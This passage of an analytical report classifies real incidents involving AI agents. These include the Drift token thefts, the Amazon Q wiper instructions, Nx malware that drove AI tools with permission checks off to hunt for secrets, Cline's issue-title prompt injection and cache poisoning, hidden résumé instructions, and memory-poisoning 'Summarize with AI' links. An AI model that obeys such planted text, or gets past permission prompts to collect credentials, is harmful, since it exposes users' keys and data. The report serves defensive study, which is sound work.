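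The thieves' identity is less clear. Members of a Telegram channel named after three known criminal groups, Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, repeatedly claimed responsibility. Larsen told Krebs on Security that no compelling evidence linked the thefts to ShinyHunters or any other known group, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what the press had reported.

On 17 September, Dissent (2025), in *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*, relayed a more specific claim that 1.5 billion records had been stolen from 760 companies. The number of companies is close to Google's, but that is weak evidence for the claim because Google's figure had been public for three weeks.

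The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) treats the Drift thieves, UNC6395, as separate from UNC6040, which had been stealing data from Salesforce customers by other means since October 2024. The FBI mentions extortion emails in ShinyHunters' name only in connection with UNC6040's victims. Mandiant was still tracking UNC6395 under its own label in 2026, so the identity of the thieves is much less well established than the theft itself.

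### What the investigators could see

Salesforce records where each request came from, what kind of program sent it and what was requested. All three helped to identify the thieves.

The network addresses were probably the most useful, because they gave customers something close to a yes-or-no test. Drift's own servers connect from a known set of addresses, so Salesloft could tell customers to suspect any successful connection made with a Drift token from elsewhere. Google also published 20 addresses that the thieves had used. Eighteen belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, and the other two belonged to rented servers. Nobody could publish a similar list for EchoLeak, because the requests would have come from the employee's own browser and Microsoft's servers.

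Programs also identify themselves to a server with a short label called a user agent. One label in this case was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", a fairly plain description of a tool for taking data from many Salesforce customers. User agents are weaker evidence, because a sender can choose any label, and another on Google's list belongs to a common programming library that plenty of legitimate software uses. The FBI cautions that a single indicator may not mean that anyone has broken in.

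The database queries connect one theft with another. Cloudflare's timeline includes a request for details of the 20 users who had logged in most recently, and Google's advisory contains a query for the same 20 fields in the same order. It is hard to explain that match except by the same tool. (The query asked for names, email addresses and phone numbers, which is a little awkward for Cloudflare's statement that the exposure was strictly limited to support cases.)

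Deleting the export jobs didn't help the thieves much. Salesforce's logs survived, Cloudflare used them to reconstruct the theft, and Larsen and colleagues told victims they could ask Salesforce for the exact queries. Victims therefore confirmed the thefts quickly. The last known exports were on 18 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and by 2 September Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare had all published accounts of what they had lost.

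But Cloudflare didn't detect the theft from its logs while it was going on. It began responding on 23 August, six days after the main export, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. Elastic wasn't notified, and found its exposed email account only because it checked after the news broke. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack considers attacks that abuse legitimate tokens hard to notice because the attackers use resources "already available to them as authorized users", as he wrote in a June 2025 column quoted by Krebs on Security. Good logs made the Drift thefts easy to confirm once people knew what to look for, but didn't make them easy to detect.

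### An attack on an AI agent or a supply-chain breach?

CyberScoop called Drift a "third-party AI agent" in its headline on the thefts, and the FBI called it "an AI chatbot". Google's advisory doesn't mention AI and refers to Drift only as a third-party application. All three descriptions are accurate, but they would lead to different classifications of the case.

One could reasonably count the Salesloft Drift thefts as an attack on an AI agent. Companies had given a chat agent permanent access to their customer records so that it could work without supervision, and the thieves used that access. A manager deciding whether to connect an agent to a customer database would want to know about the thefts.

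The access also seems to have been much broader than the job required. Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors could contact the company, but the thieves could use the credential for that connection to list every type of record in the account and to export all the support cases in about three minutes. Mandiant found other connections in 2025 that needed minimal access but had broad privileges. If companies give the next agents they connect such broad access, thieves will have more tokens worth stealing.

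The case against treating the thefts as an attack on AI is that they could have happened without it. If Cloudflare had used an ordinary contact form without AI that saved enquiries to Salesforce, the form's supplier would also have needed a token. The same intruders could have stolen that token from the same kind of cloud account and exported the same records. With either product, a token that worked only from the supplier's own IP addresses would have stopped most or all of the exports.

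Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks call the thefts a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. Mandiant covers UNC6395 in a chapter on compromised software suppliers. Kutscher (2026), summarising the same review in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Salesloft told customers who asked that its AI agents were not affected. It was referring to its agents for tasks such as researching accounts and personalising emails, which are separate from Drift and kept working.

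Like UNC6395, UNC6040 copied companies' customer records in bulk, but its method didn't require those companies to have a chat agent. Before copying the records, the group phoned employees, posed as IT support and persuaded some to approve a malicious application, often a modified version of Salesforce's own tool for moving data.

The contact-form argument seems right about how the attack worked, but the case still matters to companies that use agents, because many agents need stored credentials, and here attackers stole them and did harm. This report classifies the case as credential theft, one of the three routes by which an assistant can figure in an attack, at the level of confirmed harm. The case provides no evidence about how often outsiders manipulate models with text.

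The choice of label matters most when people count incidents. One intrusion at one supplier may have had more than 700 victims. A survey asking companies whether they had suffered an "AI agent breach" could get hundreds of yes answers from this case alone, or none, depending on how the companies understood the question.

### The Vercel intrusion of April 2026

An intrusion at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers, largely repeated the pattern. Vercel (2026) traced it to a compromise of Context AI, whose Office Suite let people use AI agents to prepare documents and take actions in their other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), an intruder got into the company's AWS environment in March and "likely" took some users' OAuth tokens, one of which appears to have been used to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel wasn't a Context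 AI customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The intruder took over that employee's account, moved into Vercel's own systems and decrypted settings that some customers had stored there without marking them as sensitive, which could include passwords and keys. Neither company reported that anyone had manipulated a model, so this too was a theft of an agent product's credentials that led to confirmed harm. It was harder to trace than the Drift thefts. Context AI had investigated its intrusion in March with the security company CrowdStrike and informed one customer, but it only learned in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens.

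## Malicious instructions in software packages: Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

In three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, outsiders wrote instructions for AI models, which the thieves who used Drift's tokens had not needed to do. All three involved coding agents, which write and edit software and can run commands on a computer. The instructions in Amazon Q never reached a model. Those in Nx did, and models followed them about a quarter of the time, but the attacker stole far more by ordinary means. An outsider probably obtained the key to publish Cline's software by manipulating the company's own agent.

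### Why coding agents attract attackers

Coding agents are a good place to look for real attacks because many developers use them and they need to run commands to be useful. Cline says its agent alone has 11 million users. A coding agent has to install software and run tests, while an assistant that summarises email can work without starting other programs.

It usually does this on a computer that holds passwords and keys. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that code editor extensions run with the user's full permissions and often have access to credentials and source code. The keys on a developer's laptop may give access to the company's cloud accounts as well as its code.

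Developers also install a lot of software written by strangers. They download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as npm, and a package can contain a script that runs during installation. Code editors can update their extensions automatically. Anyone who steals a popular project's publishing token can therefore run code on thousands of computers within hours, whether or not those computers have an AI model.

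Researchers had already demonstrated attacks on such agents. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged prompt injection flaws that the security blog Embrace The Red had described in two of its coding tools. If a user asked the agent to open a malicious file, some commands could run without approval. These were level 1 cases, like the Copilot flaws.

### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

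Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant, is available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 17 July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained an outsider's instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The extension's code is public on GitHub, where anyone can submit a pull request, or proposed change. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, could automatically run the code in a pull request before anyone had accepted it. According to an AWS bulletin (2025), the intruder used this to read the build machine's memory and extract the token that connected it to GitHub.

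The token had broader permissions than it needed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the intruder could use it to add code directly to the repository, and that the next release automatically included that code. The intruder claimed to the news site 404 Media to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". By either account, the break-in itself didn't involve a language model.

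News reports gave the extension nearly a million installations, or 964,000 in SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That figure counts every installation since the extension first appeared in Microsoft's marketplace. AWS's bulletin doesn't give the number of computers that received version 1.84.0, but it may be much lower, because GitHub's public event record shows that the corrected version, 1.85.0, followed about 31 hours later.

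AWS told SC Media that the incident had not affected any customer resources. It wrote in its bulletin that the malicious code had failed because of a syntax error, a mistake in the form of a command, such as a missing quotation mark, that stops a computer from processing it. Toulas (2025) reported in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* that some people said the code did execute but caused no harm.

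The two accounts are compatible because the outsider's code ran but no model received the instructions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes code that ran whenever the extension started. The code was supposed to pass the instructions to a separate command-line version of Amazon Q, but that call failed because of the error.

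AWS supported its conclusion much better than Microsoft supported its "No" on EchoLeak. AWS named a specific fault in code that outsiders could also examine, so its conclusion didn't depend on private logs or an absence of complaints. But AWS was less forthcoming at first. Its notice of 23 July referred to a code change that someone had "attempted", and AWS didn't acknowledge that it had distributed the code to users until the version of 25 July.

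The intruder told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater" and had deliberately made the wiper defective, as a warning to see whether Amazon would admit the problem publicly. Nobody can confirm that the defect was deliberate, because an accidental syntax error would look the same. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* appeared on the morning of 23 July, and AWS published its notice that evening, four days after releasing the corrected version. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that if the intrusion was a test, AWS had failed it.

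The case belongs at level 2, a planted instruction. The text reached customers' computers in an official product, which is further than most planted text gets, but it didn't reach an assistant. AWS has confirmed the theft of its GitHub token, which is a separate matter.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool that developers use to assemble and test large software projects. It is installed from npm about 6 million times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, where they stayed available for about four hours.

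In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner explains how the attacker got the publishing token. An Nx GitHub workflow checked the title of every pull request and passed it to the command line without sanitizing it. The attacker submitted a pull request with commands in its title, and the workflow ran them. This was an ordinary injection flaw, like SQL injection. The workflow also had permission to change the repository, because Nx still had an old default that GitHub had tightened for new repositories in 2023. The attacker used that permission to run an altered version of the publishing job, which had access to the npm token.

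The poisoned packages contained a script that ran on installation. It collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets directly. It also looked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and started any it found with settings meant to stop them from asking the user for permission. It prompted them to search the computer for files likely to be valuable, such as cryptocurrency wallets and settings files, and to write a list of their locations. The script then uploaded what it had gathered to the victim's GitHub account, in a new public repository with a name beginning "s1ngularity-repository".

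Security companies could download and count the stolen material because it was public. The table compares figures from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* with those from GitGuardian (2025), a company that monitors GitHub for leaked secrets.

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets leaked in the first wave | Over 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Private repositories made public in the second wave | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
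| Victims with at least one AI tool | About 50% | 33% |
| AI tool did as asked | Under a quarter of cases yielded data | 95 of 366 systems wrote the list |

The counts of stolen secrets agree well. GitGuardian found its 2,349 secrets in 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. Wiz found leaked secrets from over 1,700 users, and suspects that an unknown number of others ran the malware but had nothing uploaded.

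In the second wave, from 28 August, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The two companies' figures for this wave differ widely, and neither company explains why. Wiz presents its figure, which covers at least 480 accounts, as a minimum, so it seems safe to say that several thousand private repositories became public. These repositories contained many more secrets than the first wave had leaked. GitGuardian counted 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid.

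This second wave was largely avoidable. GitHub had quickly removed the repositories containing the stolen tokens, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. GitHub didn't cancel most of them until around 30 August. Wiz contacted over 50 major organisations whose secrets had leaked, and the vast majority hadn't known that the attack affected them.

### How often the AI tools complied

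The Nx data includes an unusual count of how often AI tools in real use did what a criminal asked. GitGuardian's figure is 95 of 366 systems, or 26%. GitGuardian suggests that many of the models refused, but the other 74% may not all be refusals. Some models stated outright that they wouldn't run commands that looked like an attempt to collect credentials.

Wiz's breakdown shows that refusals caused only some of the failures. Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests, Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often. Many other attempts failed because users had run out of credit or hadn't logged in, or because some copies of Claude still needed a person to approve the setting that turned off permission checks. A default setting that keeps Gemini inside the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts.

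Many tools did follow the instructions but searched only the folder that contained Nx, so the attacker repeatedly received the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

The attacker seems to have noticed some of these problems, because Wiz found at least three versions of the instructions. One presented the search as an authorised security test, but that wording apparently backfired, and Wiz could see its effect in the models' refusals.

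The outcome of the theft would have been nearly the same if none of the victims had installed an AI tool. The script had already collected the GitHub tokens by itself, and those tokens made the second wave possible. Wiz examined over 20,000 files that the malware had uploaded as potentially sensitive and found fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. Wiz also saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

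Wiz suggests that the attacker used AI because a plain-language request is more flexible than a fixed list of files, and security software may be less likely to recognise it. This approach was also less reliable, since it succeeded only if the victim had a suitable tool, the tool worked and the model followed the request.

It is debatable whether this was prompt injection. The malware started the AI tools itself and entered its request where the user's request normally goes, so there were no other instructions for it to override. The case is closer to that of the intruder who gets into the clerk's account and uses the assistant as a search tool. It reaches level 5 (confirmed harm), but the manipulated models contributed only a small part of that harm.

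### Cline, February 2026

Cline makes an open-source coding agent, but outsiders could manipulate a separate agent that the company used for its own work. Users report bugs and make requests on GitHub by opening a public "issue". On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and give a first response.

The arrangement was vulnerable because anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the issue's title went straight into the model's instructions, and the agent could run commands. Khan, a security researcher, discovered the problem later that month and tested it on a copy of Cline's repository. In every test, the model followed an instruction in the issue title to install a package before continuing its work. The package could then run whatever code the attacker had put in it.

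The agent had few permissions and couldn't publish Cline's software. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could use the agent to replace the genuine files in the cache with altered ones. When the nightly job next loaded them, it would run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

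Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried to contact Cline several more times, but got no real answer. Khan published the details on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company had removed the vulnerable workflows and started to replace its tokens within 30 minutes of publication.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces that distribute its editor extensions, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every earlier token. It had checked an npm page that listed no active tokens, but the page didn't show the exposed one.

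On 17 February somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on a user's computer. The release did not affect Cline's editor extensions.

### Did prompt injection lead to the release?

Neither Cline nor Khan has quite proved that the attacker got the token through the agent. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the tokens by manipulating the agent, and confirms that an unauthorised party used a compromised token. Khan found failures in the nightly publishing job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of someone tampering with the cache, but wrote that it was unclear whether that person had got in through the agent, which Khan called "the most obvious path". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0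 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token.

The strongest evidence came from a third source, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and recovered a deleted issue. An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January, with a title containing instructions for the agent to install a package. Five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The package came from the same account's copy of Cline's code, and its installation script would have downloaded and run another program.

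The date is surprising because Khan didn't publish the flaw until 9 February. Bargury's explanation is that Khan's test copy had been public, so anyone following Khan's activity on GitHub could have seen the test issues from early January. The new issue's wording closely resembles Khan's tests. So publishing the flaw doesn't seem to have caused the attack. It finally got Cline to fix the flaw, but too late to protect the token.

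Cline's agent ran automatically on new issues, so the text almost certainly reached it, making this at least a delivered attempt. The signs of tampering started three days later, and someone used a working publishing token two weeks after that. They could have obtained the token another way, but that would be a considerable coincidence. The manipulation therefore very likely succeeded, though this is inferred from the sequence of events. Neither Khan nor Bargury reproduces a log of what the agent did with that issue. Khan had to turn on extra logging in the test copy to follow the model's steps, so Cline's original workflow may never have recorded them.

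The harm was real but small. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted about 4,000 downloads in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. Some may have come from automated build systems, so fewer people could have been affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat intelligence team noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations at the time, which suggests the script worked on at least some machines.

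Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent back door, because it can run a background service that accepts commands. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, considered the impact of the installation low, since the script neither installed nor started that service. Plate seems right about this release, but the attacker could have published something far worse with the same token.

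It is also unclear whether the attacker was a criminal. Bargury found that the same account had probed a test repository where the software company New Relic invited researchers to look for flaws, and concluded that the account's owner was probably a bug hunter making a point. Even if that's right, the Cline incident counts as an attack in the wild rather than a demonstration, because Cline hadn't authorised it and the release went to real users. It also counts as confirmed harm, though mild.

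### Where the instructions entered

| Case | How the attacker first got in | Where the instructions were | Whether a model followed them | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Took a token from AWS's build system | In an official release of the extension | No, because the call to the model failed | 2 for the instructions |
| Nx | Put commands in a pull request title | In malware on victims' computers | In about a quarter of cases | 5, mostly through ordinary malware |
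| Cline | Probably manipulated an agent through an issue title | In a public issue | Very probably | 5, with level 4 inferred |

Of the three incidents, only Cline resembles the supplier's email with the hidden paragraph. The attacker started as an outsider, posted text where outsiders could, and relied on an agent to act on it. With Amazon Q and Nx, the attacker's own code was already running on the victim's computer before any model was involved. That code could have deleted files or copied keys directly, and in Nx it did copy keys.

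The Nx and Cline attacks are the most similar, because both attackers put instructions in the title of a GitHub submission that anyone could make. Nx passed the title to a command line, while Cline passed it to a language model with access to one. Nx could fix its flaw by treating the title as plain data, but Cline's agent had to read the title to do its job. Khan therefore advised limiting the agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands, with no ability to run other commands or edit anything. David C recommends the same remedy for confusable systems in general.

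### Why so much evidence survived

Investigators could establish much more about these cases than anyone has about Copilot, and much of the evidence in each case came from public records. With Amazon Q, outsiders could read the added code and see where it would have sent its instructions. GitHub keeps a record of individual code changes even after someone deletes the label that pointed to them, so the intruder's text was recoverable.

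StepSecurity, Likhith's employer, flagged Cline version 2.3.0 14 minutes after it appeared on npm. The registry showed that earlier versions had come from Cline's automated publishing system, with a signed statement linking each package to its source code, but this one came from a user account and had no such statement. The Nx team recognised its poisoned packages by the same omission. In both cases, npm still allowed people to install the unsigned version, so the missing statement only helped with detection.

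Some of the evidence from Nx is available because the attacker collected the stolen data in public GitHub repositories. GitHub soon deleted most of them, but GitGuardian had kept copies. At one point GitGuardian listed 1,346 of these repositories when GitHub showed only about ten. The uploads also included the results of the AI searches, so outsiders could check whether the models had followed the attacker's instructions. Normally only the victim or the AI company could check this.

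Private mailboxes have no public record like npm or GH Archive. If an office assistant followed a hidden instruction, the evidence would be in the company's own records, if it kept them, even if the attacker deleted nothing. Attacks on public software projects are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, and we can't tell from the three here whether coding agents are attacked more often than office assistants.

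Public records have gaps too. Bargury could recover the deleted issue but not the program that the package was meant to download, because the attacker had deleted that as well.

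## Hidden text in résumés and in "Summarize with AI" links

Many of the people who try to manipulate business AI systems want to promote themselves or their companies, not steal. Job applicants hide text in their résumés, hoping screening software will rank them higher, and companies use buttons on their websites to tell a visitor's AI assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Researchers have found both practices in large collections of real documents and links, but didn't measure whether the text worked.

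### Two thousand flagged résumés

As Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield*, attackers can easily reach a résumé screener because the person it evaluates also supplies the document it reads. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells hiring software. Some came from hireEZ's product for matching applicants to jobs. The rest, which went back to 2019, three years before ChatGPT, came from applicant tracking systems, which employers use to store and sort applications.

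| | Matching product | Tracking systems |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged for hidden text | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged résumés with an instruction | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| Résumés with an instruction | About 94 | About 45 |

The team flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1% of the total. Only about 140 of them, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés, contained an instruction to the model. The others contained hidden skills, work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from a job advertisement.

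The detector behind these figures first uses simple rules to find text that a person would struggle to see, such as text smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. About 2% of résumés contain such text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reads only those passages and classifies each as hidden on purpose or accidental, such as the remains of a watermark.

The team compared this with a slower detector that gives GPT-5 images of the pages and the text extracted from the file, then prompts it to identify text missing from the images. The slower detector costs over 100 times as much per résumé, and it sometimes flagged clearly visible text as hidden.

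Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés, and the team then checked samples by hand for deliberately hidden text. Both detectors flagged 517 résumés, and all 100 that the team checked contained such text. The rule-based detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 checked contained it. The slower detector alone flagged 85, of which 41 contained it. The team found none in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

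Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. By their own estimate, about 14% of the rule-based detector's hits are false alarms, so the 2,030 flagged résumés might include only about 1,750 real cases. The rate could also be higher, because a clean sample of 100 is weak evidence about the 61,151 résumés it came from. Even if 3% of those had contained hidden text that both detectors missed, a sample of that size would have included none of them about one time in twenty. Roughly 1% is a reasonable estimate, but the true rate could be a little lower or much higher.

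Other companies' figures vary widely. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI. ManpowerGroup may be including text hidden by accident, but that can't fully explain its higher figure if its applicants resemble hireEZ's. The rules at hireEZ flagged only 2% of résumés, and that was before GPT-5 discarded the accidental cases.

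The highest figure comes from Greenhouse's survey *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which 41% of 1,200 US job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. The survey counted people, while the scans counted documents, so someone who had tried the trick in one application out of fifty would still have answered yes. Some respondents may also have thought the question covered ordinary tailoring of a résumé to the job. The scans are better evidence of what employers' systems receive.

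### An older trick

Before employers screened résumés with language models, they used software that searched for particular words, so applicants hid those words in their résumés in tiny white letters. Fortune (2024) reported that the trick had "been around for years" and had resurfaced as more employers adopted AI screening.

The hireEZ data fit that history well. In the tracking systems, the share of résumés flagged stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023. It jumped to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of getting caught caused the fall. But only 4.3% of the flagged résumés in that dataset contained instructions, so most of the extra ones in 2024 presumably contained keywords. The revival of the old trick that Fortune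 described seems a better explanation.

Summaries of the study obscure this. According to the paper's abstract, the practice has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the matching product, however, the rate fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), an article from Duke University, where one of the researchers works, describes the hidden text as "instructions", but in more than nine in ten of the flagged résumés it was not.

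Kingery also reports that the numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. This presumably refers to the estimated number of flagged résumés passing through hireEZ each month. For both this increase and the falling rate to be correct, the total number of résumés hireEZ handles each month would have had to grow about tenfold.

Whether hidden keywords count as prompt injection is debatable. Zhang and colleagues include them because the applicant secretly adds material to the model's input to change the result. They also think keywords may work better than commands, since many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and may lose a command in the process. Barach's narrower definition requires the model to treat the applicant's text as an instruction. Barach regards false claims in visible text as a problem of truthfulness rather than prompt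 injection.

The narrower definition is more useful for judging how often outsiders take control of a model. A screener that gives an applicant credit for a hidden line about ten years of programming is doing what the employer asked, but with information the employer can't see. It would presumably have given the same credit if the line had been visible. The remedy is also different, because comparing the visible page with the extracted text works much better than using existing prompt injection detectors. Zhang and colleagues tried three of these detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had confirmed hidden text. Two caught only 5% and 7% of those 100, because a hidden list of skills reads much like a visible one. The third caught 87%, but only by flagging the vast majority of all the résumés.

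The study found about 140 attempted prompt injections and nearly 1,900 cases of an older technique, some of them false alarms. Applicants may not have added the hidden text themselves. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some people may have used templates without knowing they contained it. ManpowerGroup's Max Leaming suggested in Dodds (2025), *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, that recruiters or services that send out applications might be adding it.

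### Did any of it change a hiring decision?

Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the hidden text helped applicants get interviews, because their data didn't show who got one. They chose not to test the text on live screening systems, where it might have harmed real applicants. According to Kingery, people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. The résumés with instructions therefore count as planted instructions (level 2). Those from the matching product are probably delivered attempts (level 3), because the product was in real use, but a résumé from 2019 may never have reached a language model.

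Experiments show that such text can work. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job after adding a sentence to one of them. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, a sentence of plain praise moved the résumé up 4.2 places on average with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. A candidate starting from an average position among ten can rise only 4.5 places, so the résumé must usually have finished at or near the top. With OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini, praise moved it up only 0.6 places on average, but a direct command moved it up 2.4.

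The praise contained no instruction, so the distinction between deceiving a model and commanding it isn't entirely clear. But praise can easily sway a model's choice between equally qualified candidates, since nothing else distinguishes them.

Baxi and colleagues also mixed five candidates with ten years of experience and five with half as much. With DeepSeek, a command raised the less experienced candidates by 6.5 places on average. If the model otherwise ranked the five experienced candidates first, a typical weaker candidate would have moved from eighth place to first or second. The researchers write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" overtake stronger ones, which seems too mild for that model and command. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. In the test with equally qualified candidates, it nearly disappeared with DeepSeek once about 80% of the résumés contained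 the text.

An employer's system may work quite differently from a single request to rank ten documents, especially if it removes hidden text first. In Barach's test, every injected résumé succeeded against an undefended screener, but the screener was a simulation that Barach had programmed to obey certain kinds of text, so the result doesn't show how an employer's system would respond either.

One graduate told the New York Times that roughly 60 applications had led to a single interview. After the graduate added hidden prompts written by ChatGPT, roughly 30 applications led to six interviews and eventually a job. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large change, but the newspaper was presumably looking for such stories, and nobody knows what else about the applications differed or whether those employers used a language model.

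Recruiters doubt that the trick works. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that it wouldn't work on any legitimate tracking system Peditto could think of, and Leaming called the odds "incredibly slim". They may be right about current systems, but people who catch these attempts mainly see the ones that failed. The Star reports that some prompts get past the checks and that recruiters find them only afterwards.

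The most persuasive evidence comes from people, mentioned by Dodds, who claim that their hidden instructions made recruiting bots write to them in capital-letter poetry or send them a recipe for flan. It is hard to think of another reason for a recruiter's message to include such a recipe. If the stories are true, these were successful manipulations (level 4), though no employer seems to have lost anything.

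### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Most major AI assistants accept links that contain a ready-made request. When someone clicks such a link, the assistant opens in that person's account and runs the request. News sites can use these links to offer readers a summary, but attackers can use them too. In an attack that researchers call "re-prompt", the request sends the assistant to a malicious website.

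Noam Kochavi, a security researcher at Microsoft, was searching links in emails for that attack, according to The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Many of the results were innocent, but one request contained the word "remember". It came from what looked like a legitimate education company. The company's website had "Summarize with AI" buttons for all the major assistants, and the links behind them contained instructions to write a summary and to remember the company.

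Microsoft (2026) named the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". Suppose the accounts clerk clicks one of these buttons under an article by a company that sells invoicing software. The clerk gets a summary, and the assistant may also save a note that the company is a trusted source on invoicing. When the clerk asks months later which invoicing software to buy, the assistant recommends that company.

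As with the memory poisoning in CoSnitch, the effect can last because many assistants save short notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects, and add them to the model's context in later conversations. A note planted with one click can therefore keep reappearing. Giorgio Severi, who tests Microsoft's AI systems for weaknesses, said on the podcast that when several agents share a memory, an attack on one could affect another.

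Some memory systems use a language model to condense what they store, which can make a planted note more persuasive. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that condensing can turn a tentative remark into a flat statement and drop its source. In one test, agents with a false memory that a user called Alice was an administrator wrongly granted requests about 80% of the time, whether the memory gave no source, named a user or cited a forged authority. A note that calls a company "the best" might therefore still influence an assistant long after the memory has lost any sign that the company wrote it.

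*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems for agents and found that planted text affected later tasks in all of them. One system retrieved the text in about 33% of later tasks, and two retrieved it in over 80%. An agent can retrieve the text without acting on it, and these figures can't be applied to Copilot or ChatGPT, which have their own memory systems.

These requests are plainly instructions, unlike a hidden list of skills. The assistant receives the text as if the user had typed it, as in the Nx attack, but the user only meant to ask for a summary. The technique therefore seems fair to call prompt injection, even though the attacker needs the user to click the link.

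### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links from email traffic. (The introduction to its post gives the number as "over 50", as does Kochavi.) They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. According to Microsoft, all the companies, including one security vendor, were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers.

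The figures changed when others repeated them. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports "over 50 companies", but that figure is the number of requests, not the number of businesses behind them. The entry is AI-generated and appears in the same incident monitor that exaggerated SearchLeak.

Microsoft's figure of fifty counts requests in emailed links, so it may leave out many buttons that people would see only while browsing. Microsoft doesn't report how many emails contained the links or how many people clicked them, but it published a search that some customers can use to see which of their employees did.

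Microsoft does not report any answer that changed because of a planted note. It writes that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but gives no measurements. It also says that several behaviours people had reported earlier no longer worked in Copilot. It shows a saved memory that names a website as a trusted source, but this is a demonstration with a fictional website (level 1).

The post describes real attempts to plant recommendations, but it opens with a hypothetical finance chief whose company commits millions to a supplier that a poisoned assistant recommended. Readers could easily mistake this for a real case, because it is followed by the sentence "This isn't a thought experiment." The 50 requests belong at level 2, or at level 3 wherever somebody clicked.

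### Motive, cost and visibility

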